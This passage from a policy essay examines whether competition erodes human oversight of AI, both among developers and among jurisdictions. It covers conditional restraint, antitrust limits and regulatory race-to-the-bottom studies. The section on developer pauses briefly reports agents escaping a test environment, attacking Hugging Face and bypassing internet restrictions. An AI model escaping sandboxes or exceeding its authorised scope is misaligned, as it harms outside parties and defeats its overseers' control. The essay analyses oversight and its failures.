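With $L=0.5$ and $\delta=0.9$, the lenders can sustain review if each would catch the other within 15 rounds. If they care less about the future and $\delta$ is 0.7, each must catch the other within 4 rounds. Mutual restraint is therefore harder to sustain in a race to AGI, because a developer that expects the race to end in two years has little reason to fear retaliation in the third.

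Rivals therefore need to see and verify one another's restraint, and be ready to respond if one of them cheats. Where they can, restraint may spread. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, a developer that convincingly commits to a slower and safer path should lead its competitors to slow down as well, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing because, although anyone can see a company delay a product launch, few outsiders can see how carefully its staff check an AI system.

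### Anthropic's conditions

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

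Anthropic conceded in the same document that this had not happened yet. It withdrew the pledge because it thought it likely would, much as a lender in the game drops review once it expects its rival to do so. The pledge may also have been weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

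Rivals had copied part of the original policy. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies added filters against bioweapons requests, as Anthropic had. Anthropic had found those safeguards affordable. It doubted that any company acting alone could meet the requirements for much more capable models, and it complained that governments had moved slowly. Companies therefore seem to have followed Anthropic's example most readily on safeguards that cost them little, which are also the ones that competition threatens least.

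In place of the old pledge, Anthropic made commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.
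- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Only the commitment to match careful competitors is fully conditional restraint, and one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. Suppose five competitors have such models, and Anthropic has a 90% chance of finding strong evidence of safety at each, independently of the others. The chance of finding it at all five is then 59%, and with ten competitors it falls to 35%. More developers make this kind of restraint harder to sustain, even if each is usually careful.

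Anthropic kept the appendix of conditions in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

### A letter and several pauses

Employees were the next to ask for joint restraint. On 28 July, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. They cited "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

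The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter. Their endorsements did not commit either company to slowing down. The letter could still help a little, because each company learned that senior people at its rivals would also prefer a slower race, and a firm that expects restraint from others has less reason to cheat first. The US government has so far taken only a small step. In November Anthropic's chief executive welcomed a US hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could let the governments warn each other but cannot slow AI development.

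The companies did pause some work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the breach forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI slowed broader development and paused work on its next model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

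Anthropic, whose models had caused similar but less severe incidents, halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a halt to training and to tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This was probably the year's costliest publicly visible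 restraint, and the reported reason had nothing to do with rivals. By mid-November OpenAI was arranging for evaluators to study its largest reinforcement learning run, so it had presumably resumed training at scale or was about to.

### Promises of access and what evaluators got

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies then coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators would provide the verification that conditional restraint needs, because a company could learn from them whether a rival was keeping its promises without seeing the rival's secrets. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators whatever other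 companies did.

Altman said that day that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly does not treat this as an endorsement of any specific policy. Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

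Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed that companies need to coordinate. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports his argument that they already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. In the lending game's terms, he thinks $L$ is large enough for each firm to be careful by itself. That may be right about a chatbot that annoys its users, but it is much less convincing for harm to outsiders, such as the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into, because outsiders do not choose whether to buy the product.

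Two weeks later, on 29 September, Meta nevertheless signed a broader promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that refuses to slow down can still accept an auditor, because that is a smaller sacrifice.

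Anthropic acted on its pledge after 33 days. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

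OpenAI took 65 days and offered less, announcing pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the limits. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information from it to protect security or intellectual property. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI concedes that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilots much more restrictive than the access Altman had pledged.

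OpenAI can reasonably reply that its assessors can receive unreleased model checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them, and that it called the pilot a first phase. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot falls short of the September pledge. In early December, Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* judged that neither lab was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

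More access will not help evaluators who cannot read what they receive. When researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Like the software company's code reviewers, they turned to AI because they were short of human attention.

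### Example, accident or fear of regulation

The restraint of 2026 has at least three possible explanations. Companies may have followed their rivals' example, reacted to their own incidents or tried to head off regulation. A company following its rivals would probably act soon after them, do roughly what they did and end its restraint when they do. A company reacting to its own incidents would probably pause the work that went wrong and resume once it had fixed the problem, whatever others did. A company that fears regulation would probably offer what regulators are asking for and lose interest when the threat fades.

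Incidents are the best explanation for the pauses. OpenAI paused twice after its own agents misbehaved, and Anthropic halted the kind of evaluation in which its models had caused trouble. The timing alone does not prove this, since a company could use an incident as an excuse for a pause it already wanted. But following rivals explains little, because neither company is known to have waited for the other or resumed because the other had.

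Altman's pledge is the best evidence that one company's example can influence another, as it came within hours of Amodei's and matched its wording. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how example can work even without a bargain. He asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies then take much more interest in it. Amodei has a stake in this account, but it is plausible where a few hundred researchers can choose their employer. It also suggests that competition for staff can sometimes protect oversight while competition for customers weakens it.

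OpenAI's decision to admit evaluators in November is harder to explain. OpenAI linked the pilot to the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company at about the same time, citing the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, while Mowshowitz thinks that nobody was forcing it. By then OpenAI had its own incident, a rival's example and a hostile state government to consider, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which mattered most.

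The companies probably had little fear of federal regulation in mid-September, when President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They could still have worried about states and courts. Their public calls for regulation do not settle the matter either, because a company may want common rules to be careful without falling behind. Anthropic and OpenAI had also both filed to sell shares to the public, which gave them a commercial reason to look prudent.

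A clear test of conditional restraint would be a company with no recent incident pausing because a rival had paused, or resuming because a rival had cheated. None of these episodes is such a test. The closest is OpenAI's narrower version of the evaluator pledge, but Anthropic did not respond by withdrawing METR's access. In November Amodei said that Anthropic had taken further steps of its own and asked for legislation, which is consistent with thinking that voluntary promises are useful but will not bind everyone.

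### Whether competition law allows it

The Sherman Act, the founding statute of American competition law, allows a company to slow down on its own but prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict what their industry produces. Four subscribers to AI products filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. They argue that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed to slow down together, which could leave customers with fewer improvements for the same price. Their lawyers don't object to safety as such, but want each company to answer for its own conduct.

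John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult legal position. They had openly called for a slowdown, and competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks they would have been safer working on common safety protocols, with delayed releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He would defend such agreements as ancillary restraints, limits on competition that serve a legitimate joint project.

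A European antitrust case against carmakers helps distinguish agreements on pace from agreements on oversight. The carmakers had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. Their agreement limited a safeguard, whereas an agreement among AI developers to use a minimum level of human oversight would leave each free to do more. That should be easier to defend, although it still raises costs. An agreement to release no model above a certain capability looks much more like a limit on output.

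Holland & Knight finds that existing American law, such as the statute covering joint research, offers only partial protection, and suggests involving the government. Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown among today's leaders could also protect them from newcomers. Mistral, a French rival, accuses some of them of seeking regulation for that purpose.

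Altman says the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. He is probably right about embedded evaluators, since each company can sign its own contract with METR without making any agreement with a competitor. Lawyers were still debating the rest in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation needs special protection. This uncertainty makes conditional restraint riskier, because the more precisely companies state their conditions and respond to one another, the more easily a plaintiff can call the result an agreement.

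### The firms that use AI

The developers' pauses are mostly a poor guide to how thousands of lenders, insurers and software companies will decide how much human review to keep. There are only a handful of developers, so they can watch one another, and their incidents make the news. A lender that stops reading its files doesn't announce it, and its rivals may find out only when its prices fall. The pauses also applied to training and testing models, so they did nothing to preserve review by loan officers.

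In August, Anthropic reported pausing riskier training and also made automated approval the default for many Claude Code users. The two decisions need not conflict, but they show that a developer can be more cautious in its own laboratory while its customers delegate more of their decisions to AI.

Developers can still affect those customers through what they sell. Lenders could not delegate decisions to GPT-6.1 Astra while OpenAI held it back, though many could use another company's model. A supplier could also ship its lending software with human review on by default and publish how many customers turn it off. Lenders would then have some of the visibility into rivals that developers have, without inspecting one another's offices.

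A direct agreement between lenders would be harder. If ten lenders promised to spend 20 minutes on every file, they would in effect be agreeing to handle fewer loans at a higher cost, which is close to what competition law forbids. They could instead ask a regulator to require the reviews, but each would then have to worry about competitors in neighboring countries.

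## Whether jurisdictions race to the bottom on human oversight

A national rule requiring human review of loans would mean that lenders need not trust one another to keep human reviewers, but the government that makes the rule also competes with other governments. If a neighboring country lets AI approve loans by itself, its lenders may grow faster and investors may prefer to build there. Governments could then race to the bottom by loosening their review rules to compete.

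The theory of a race to the bottom assumes that business activity can move, or can grow in one country at another's expense. It also assumes that rules influence where the activity goes and that governments will give something up for it. A race is even more likely if part of the harm falls on foreigners, whom a government has less reason to protect.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of these premises. Suppose two countries require human review. If one drops the requirement, it draws activity worth 10 from the other. Dropping it also causes net harm of 12 after counting firms' savings, with 8 at home and 4 in the other country. The first country therefore gains 2, while the other loses 14. If the second country also drops the requirement, it wins back the lost activity, and each country bears 12 of harm, 8 from its own firms and 4 from its neighbour's. Both are then 12 worse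 off than at the start, yet neither would gain by restoring the requirement alone.

If only activity worth 7 could move, the first country would lose 1 by dropping the rule, and both would keep it. They would also keep it if all 12 of harm stayed at home, because a country would then suffer 12 to gain 10. But a race can happen even when no harm falls abroad. If activity worth 15 could move, a country would drop the rule even if its own people bore all the harm.

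Governments rarely know how much business activity would move, so they have to judge whether a company's threat to leave is credible. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) describes a survey in which almost half of senior officials in American state environmental agencies thought enforcement was important to firms choosing where to build. Pollution control is usually a modest part of a firm's costs, so some of these officials may have overestimated the influence of enforcement, but even a mistaken belief can start a race to the bottom.

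### Who loses when standards fall

The argument that jurisdictions race to the bottom began in company law. An American company can choose which state's law governs its internal affairs, wherever it does business. New Jersey and Delaware relaxed their laws to attract companies, and in 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis called this a race "not of diligence but of laxity". *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) recounts that William Cary argued in 1974 that competition forced states to favour managers over shareholders, and that he called for a federal minimum. Ralph Winter answered that a company under harmful rules would struggle to raise money, and that its falling share price would invite a takeover. Both men thought competition made the rules laxer, but they disagreed about whether that was bad.

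Winter's answer is much less reassuring about automated lending because a wrongly refused borrower, unlike a shareholder whose managers choose bad rules, has no shares to sell. The lender's share price may even rise when it stops paying reviewers. Cary worried that the people who choose the rules do not bear the consequences, and that worry fits lenders and borrowers better than managers and shareholders.

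Richard Revesz extended the defence of competition to pollution in 1992. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997), a reply to his critics, compares states that want industry to sellers of the right to locate there. He asks why competition should be harmful in this market when it is useful in most others. He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which each state sets a tax on capital and an environmental standard. Competition pushes the tax down until it only covers the public services that firms use. A state then relaxes its standard only as long as its residents value the extra wages more than the cleaner air they give up. In the model, the resulting standard is also the best one for society as a whole.

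This contradicts the two-country example because they assume different values for a departing firm. In the example, the country that loses activity is 10 poorer. In Oates and Schwab's model, a state gains almost nothing overall from one more factory, since the factory's taxes only pay for its services and its wages only just make up for its pollution. A state that loses such a factory has little reason to retaliate. Governments that compete for AI companies seem to value them more than that.

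Revesz concedes that under strategic competition, a firm with market power can extract overly weak rules from a state, but he argues that a state with market power can equally impose overly strict rules on firms. He adds that a national standard may only shift the competition to other policies. If a treaty fixed the amount of human review, for instance, governments could still compete for AI companies with tax breaks or weaker liability laws.

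He treats harm that crosses borders separately, as a compelling reason for federal regulation if the regulation addresses that harm. American air quality rules measured pollution near its source, so states had a reason to encourage taller chimneys that sent it further away. The country had two chimneys above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. A government could do something similar with AI by requiring human review of decisions about its own residents while hosting companies that make unreviewed decisions about everyone else.

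Swire objects that the competitive model assumes officials can measure costs and benefits perfectly and always do what citizens want. The first assumption is especially doubtful for human oversight. A minister can count the jobs at a new AI company within a year, but nobody counts the creditworthy people its system refused loans. Even a well-meaning government would then give up too much oversight, because it could see the gain but not most of the loss.

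### The pull of strict markets

Competition can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel argued that access to a large, strict market can raise standards. The best-known example is California's rules on car emissions. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, and once they were building cleaner cars they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, later described EU rules spreading in the same way and called this the Brussels effect. In her account, it requires a large market, a government able and willing to regulate strictly, and customers who cannot easily move out of its reach. Following one standard everywhere must also be cheaper for a company than offering a different version in each market.

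Swire thought Vogel's argument applied to only a small subset of environmental laws. The argument works well for the design of a product, such as a car, but much less well for how the product is made, because a manufacturer can run a clean factory in one country and a dirty one in another.

Strict rules in one market are likely to spread the ability to oversee AI more widely than the practice of overseeing it. A company that sells lending software in Germany may have to build a screen that explains each decision and a control that stops the system. It will probably include both in the version it sells elsewhere, since removing them saves little. But a bank using the software needs staff time to review each file. It can employ reviewers only for its German borrowers and save the full cost of reviewing files in another country.

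So far even the weaker form of this effect is hard to find. Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many countries that could have copied the EU have instead avoided hard regulation, worked through other regional bodies or sought direct relationships with the United States and China. This evidence only covers laws, though, and companies could in principle apply a strict standard to products they sell abroad even if no other government copied the law.

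### Pollution inspectors in competing states

American pollution control is a good test of enforcement because every state works under the same federal minimum standards. To enforce them itself, a state must have rules at least as strict, but it then has wide discretion over how often to inspect and whom to punish. In 2003, state agencies carried out 96% of inspections and 88% of punitive actions under the Clean Water Act.

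Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. His companion paper, which uses the same data, gives the details. It measures annual inspections and enforcement actions, each divided by the number of regulated facilities. In slightly simplified notation, it estimates

$$E_{it} = \rho \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}E_{jt} + \beta X_{it} + s_i + y_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

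$E_{it}$ is enforcement in state $i$ in year $t$, and the sum is its competitors' average enforcement, weighted by $w_{ij}$. The companion paper treats states in the same economic region as competitors and gives more weight to populous ones, so Ohio's competitors are Illinois, Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin. The term $X_{it}$ covers conditions such as unemployment and the governor's party, $s_i$ covers lasting differences between states, $y_t$ covers events that affect all states in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. If $\rho$ is above zero, a state tends to inspect less when its competitors inspect less.

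Ohio and Indiana may each react to the other, which would distort a simple comparison of their enforcement. Konisky therefore predicts competitors' enforcement from their own characteristics, such as income and population density. Indiana's characteristics should affect how strictly it inspects its plants, but they should affect Ohio's inspections only through Indiana's enforcement.

A positive $\rho$ is still not enough to show a race to the bottom, because it would also appear if states were copying one another's improvements. Suppose Ohio inspects 30% of its plants each year. If its competitors cut their rate from 20% to 15%, the race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that Ohio will inspect less too. If they instead raise their rate from 40% to 45%, the theory predicts no response, since Ohio already looks more attractive to polluters.

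Konisky found clear evidence that states react to their competitors, but not in this lopsided way, since they responded both when it could win them investment and when it could lose them some. *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, his doctoral thesis, reports that some states weakened their efforts under competition while others strengthened theirs. The companion paper looked for a race among the states that should be most vulnerable, namely those with small, slow-growing or polluting economies or easily moved industries. It found modest evidence that small economies responded more and little support for the other predictions.

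Other researchers reached different conclusions with similar methods. A study by Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found that states reacted to competitors with stricter policies but not to those with laxer ones, which looks more like a race to the top. Neal Woods found the opposite for mining rules, where states adjusted their enforcement only when it was stricter than their competitors'.

Konisky and Woods have since studied the question together in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*. They examine 35 years of enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and do find the lopsided pattern, which in mining was stronger under Republican presidents. This differs substantially from the 2007 result, at least for air pollution, and the longer period is a good reason to give the new result more weight. However, the study does not cover water or hazardous waste, and a race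 that depends partly on who is president does not follow automatically from having many jurisdictions.

### Rights on paper and in practice

Labour laws and their enforcement can both vary, so studies of labour standards can compare the two, unlike the American pollution studies. *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) covered 135 countries over 17 years and found that countries tend to lower their own standards in response to cuts elsewhere. The connection was clearer in labour practices than in laws, and it was strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

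An earlier version, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), describes the data, an index of 37 kinds of violation of collective rights, such as the right to strike or join a union. Of these, 21 concern missing or inadequate laws, and the rest concern breaches in practice. The index leaves out minimum wages and working conditions. The paper estimates an equation much like Konisky's, but gives more weight to larger economies because a change in a large country's standards should redirect more investment.

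In that version, which covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002, a fall of one standard deviation in standards elsewhere led a country to lower its own by 3.8%. The effect is small in any one year, but it can add up if many countries respond to one another. Scores for law and practice were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.20, so a country with good laws could easily have poor enforcement. Both scores fell over the period, and practice fell faster. The researchers suspect that some governments passed respectable laws and then overlooked violations to attract investors, but accept that others may have been unable to enforce their laws.

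In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) argue that labour researchers were too quick to conclude that countries were racing to the bottom on labour standards. Earlier studies did not separate the effect of competitors' labour practices worsening from the effect of their improving. Using data on most of the world's countries over nearly three decades, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no evidence that a country's labour practices worsen after those of its closest export competitors do.

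Their result weakens the inference from "countries influence one another" to "countries drag one another down", but it does not directly refute Davies and Vadlamannati, who studied competition for investment rather than export markets. The downward trend in the data makes a race plausible, but a political change that weakened unions in many countries could have produced some of that trend.

Competition can also stop standards from rising without making them fall, which scholars call regulatory chill. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest an indirect way to detect it. If countries improve their standards once their competitors do, then some of the countries that did not improve were probably waiting for their competitors to act. For AI, chill may matter more than falling standards, because many countries have no rule on human oversight to weaken.

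The claim that competition erodes enforcement more than law therefore rests mainly on the labour study. The pollution studies show that enforcement can respond to rivals, but because a federal minimum was in place, they cannot show that written law would have resisted competition better. Competition can also weaken written law. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods 2021) found that economic competition between states helped spread state laws that forbid environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires.

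There are good reasons to expect enforcement to weaken before the laws themselves. Repealing a protection requires a public vote, whereas an agency can quietly cut its inspections and quietly restore them if a scandal follows. A duty of human oversight is especially easy to weaken because compliance is hard to observe. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions but can't tell from a loan officer's signature whether the officer spent twenty minutes reading the file or one. A government could keep the duty in law and attract lenders by never checking how long reviewers spend.

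A jurisdiction's oversight might weaken without any decision to relax it. A regulator that makes 100 inspections a year reaches one in five firms if 500 firms use AI, but only one in fifty if 5,000 do. According to Chatham House, the EU set aside just €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Inspection rates could therefore fall because budgets are fixed rather than because jurisdictions are competing. Researchers could distinguish these causes by applying Konisky's method to AI. They would record inspections and penalties per firm that uses AI for important decisions, then check whether these rates fall faster in countries whose competitors have cut theirs.

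### Four rules on automated decisions

Nobody has collected such data yet, so the only evidence available is a few changes in written law. A looser rule alone does not establish a race, because lobbyists could obtain one in a country with no rivals, lawmakers could be repairing a rule that did not work, or governments could all have become more optimistic about AI at the same time. The case for a race is stronger if a government loosened its rule after a competitor did, cited the competitor as its reason, and would otherwise have left the rule alone.

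The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk uses and a year later to AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

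The European Commission's main stated reason for the change was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, and that some countries had not yet appointed authorities. It also presented the change as part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive. The first reason would make the change a repair to a rule that was not ready, and it has some force, because a bank cannot easily show that its oversight is adequate if nobody has agreed how to measure it.

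Competition probably contributed as well. Chatham House attributes the EU's general shift away from safety to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth. France and Germany had already cited competitiveness when they lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. Industry lobbying also played a part. The digital industry's annual spending on it in Brussels reportedly grew by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. Fear of American retaliation is different from competition for investment, because a country threatened by a stronger one may relax a rule without expecting to attract any companies.

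Whether the duties take effect in December 2027 will help to distinguish these explanations. If late standards were the main problem, the duties should take effect once the standards exist. Another postponement with the standards in place would be much better evidence of a race. The delay gives lenders sixteen extra months without Article 14, which is long enough for rivals to copy a lender that drops human review. Borrowers still have some protection, because the EU's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions and the revised credit directive gives them a right to human intervention.

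Britain has relaxed its limits on automated decisions. After leaving the EU, it kept the EU rule that an organisation could make a significant decision about someone by wholly automated means only with their explicit consent, under specific legal authority or where a contract made it necessary. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions in general, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them challenge it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as wholly automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a hurried signature should not count as human review.

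The government justified the Act mainly by growth, and estimated that its measures as a whole would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. In 2021, before the current competition over AI, a government taskforce had proposed removing the restriction altogether as a benefit of leaving the EU. A rival's recent deregulation is therefore unlikely to have caused the change, although competition for investment may help explain why a new governing party kept the idea.

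British companies can receive personal data freely from the EU only as long as the European Commission considers British data law adequate. That also gave ministers an incentive to keep the right to human intervention, so the need for access to a strictly regulated market may have limited how far Britain weakened the rule. But this right, like the one in the EU's credit directive, protects only people who ask for human intervention.

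Colorado's 2024 AI act let people appeal adverse decisions in areas such as lending, employment and housing, with human review where technically feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite worrying about its effect on the state's technology industry and about a patchwork of state laws. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, by which time the federal government and xAI had both sued.

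Of the four cases, this one fits the theory most closely, because the governor openly feared that a strict state would suffer if it acted alone. But other states did not lower their standards to attract Colorado's companies. Most had never adopted a comparable law, and Virginia's governor vetoed one in 2025, arguing that it would discourage jobs and investment. *Regulatory chill* therefore describes the other states better than a race does. Colorado acted first, few states followed, and Colorado then partly reversed course. The lawsuits and federal threats make it impossible to say how far competition alone would have pushed the state.

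California, by contrast, banned employers in 2026 from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Supporters wanted a person to remain responsible for a decision that can take away someone's livelihood. A year earlier Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, objecting to notification requirements that would also have covered harmless tools. The 2026 law was narrower than that bill but stricter than the state's previous rules, even though California has the most AI companies to lose.

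California's ban contradicts what a simple race theory predicts, but California is hardly a typical state. Its economy is so large that few employers would leave the state just to fire people by algorithm. Revesz's point about market power and the modest evidence on small economies both suggest that a large state can sustain stricter rules than a small one. The ban also adds little work for employers, because dismissals are far less frequent than loan decisions and a manager can review each one. It could still fail in practice if managers simply sign the list the system produces.

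Together, these laws are weak evidence for a general race to the bottom. Governments worry about losing investment, and this has probably made some rules looser than they would otherwise be. But there is no good evidence in any of the four cases that a government weakened human oversight because a particular rival had just done so.

### Why an AI service is unlike a factory

An AI company that moves abroad does not necessarily escape the rules of the places where its customers live, whereas a factory that moves usually no longer has to follow its old country's environmental rules. The EU's AI Act applies to suppliers anywhere in the world if they put a system on the European market or if people use its output there. Similarly, a lender that runs its model on servers in another country still needs permission to lend in Egypt if it lends to Egyptians.

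Sources disagree about whether strict rules drive AI companies away, as the race theory assumes. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move to countries with fewer restrictions, but it gives no figures. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) claims that investment flows toward regulated markets. The disagreement matters most for rules on how companies develop models, since a laboratory can move its researchers and computers. It matters less for a rule on who must check a loan, because a government can apply that rule to everyone who lends to its residents.

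A company that dislikes such a rule can refuse to serve the market, but few would give up the EU's 450 million people to avoid paying reviewers. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he said days later that it had no plans to leave. Leaving is cheaper for an AI company than for a manufacturer, which would have to abandon buildings and machines. The threat is much more credible in a small country, where a supplier may decide that the customers are not worth a separate version of the product.

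Competition between jurisdictions returns when the work itself can cross borders. Suppose one country requires software companies to have a person read every code change, and its neighbour does not. Customers can switch to the neighbour's cheaper software without anyone relocating, which leaves the strict country's companies in the position of the lender that kept its reviewers and earned nothing. The strict country could prevent this by applying the same requirement to imported software, but it would then have to verify how foreign companies reviewed their code, which is harder than checking a lender in its own capital.

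Human review can also be done abroad. A bank could meet its duty by hiring reviewers in a country with lower wages, which would make oversight cheaper and reduce the temptation to abolish the rule. Whether borrowers would be as well protected depends on whether those reviewers can overrule the bank's system in practice or only approve its recommendations.

Governments may also compete without trying to attract companies. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of a rival power. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. This kind of competition doesn't depend on activity moving between countries, because a government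 can fear a foreign model even if no researcher or customer crosses the border.

Abiri argues that sacrificing oversight to gain a lead makes sense only if the lead lasts, oversight slows development considerably, and the extra speed improves security by more than the loss of oversight reduces it. He disputes all three conditions and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If dropping oversight gave a country 10 units of benefit for one year but caused 8 units of harm every year, after five years the country would have gained 10 and lost 40.

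A government might instead conclude from the shrinking gap that each month of delay matters more, because its rival is only months behind. Firms with similar technologies are likewise more tempted to deploy too early. Abiri's argument is strongest for oversight that slows frontier AI development little or not at all. For example, a country could require loan officers to read files and still compete for the lead in AI, because that rule does not slow the training of the next model.

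## Forum shopping and gaps between regulators

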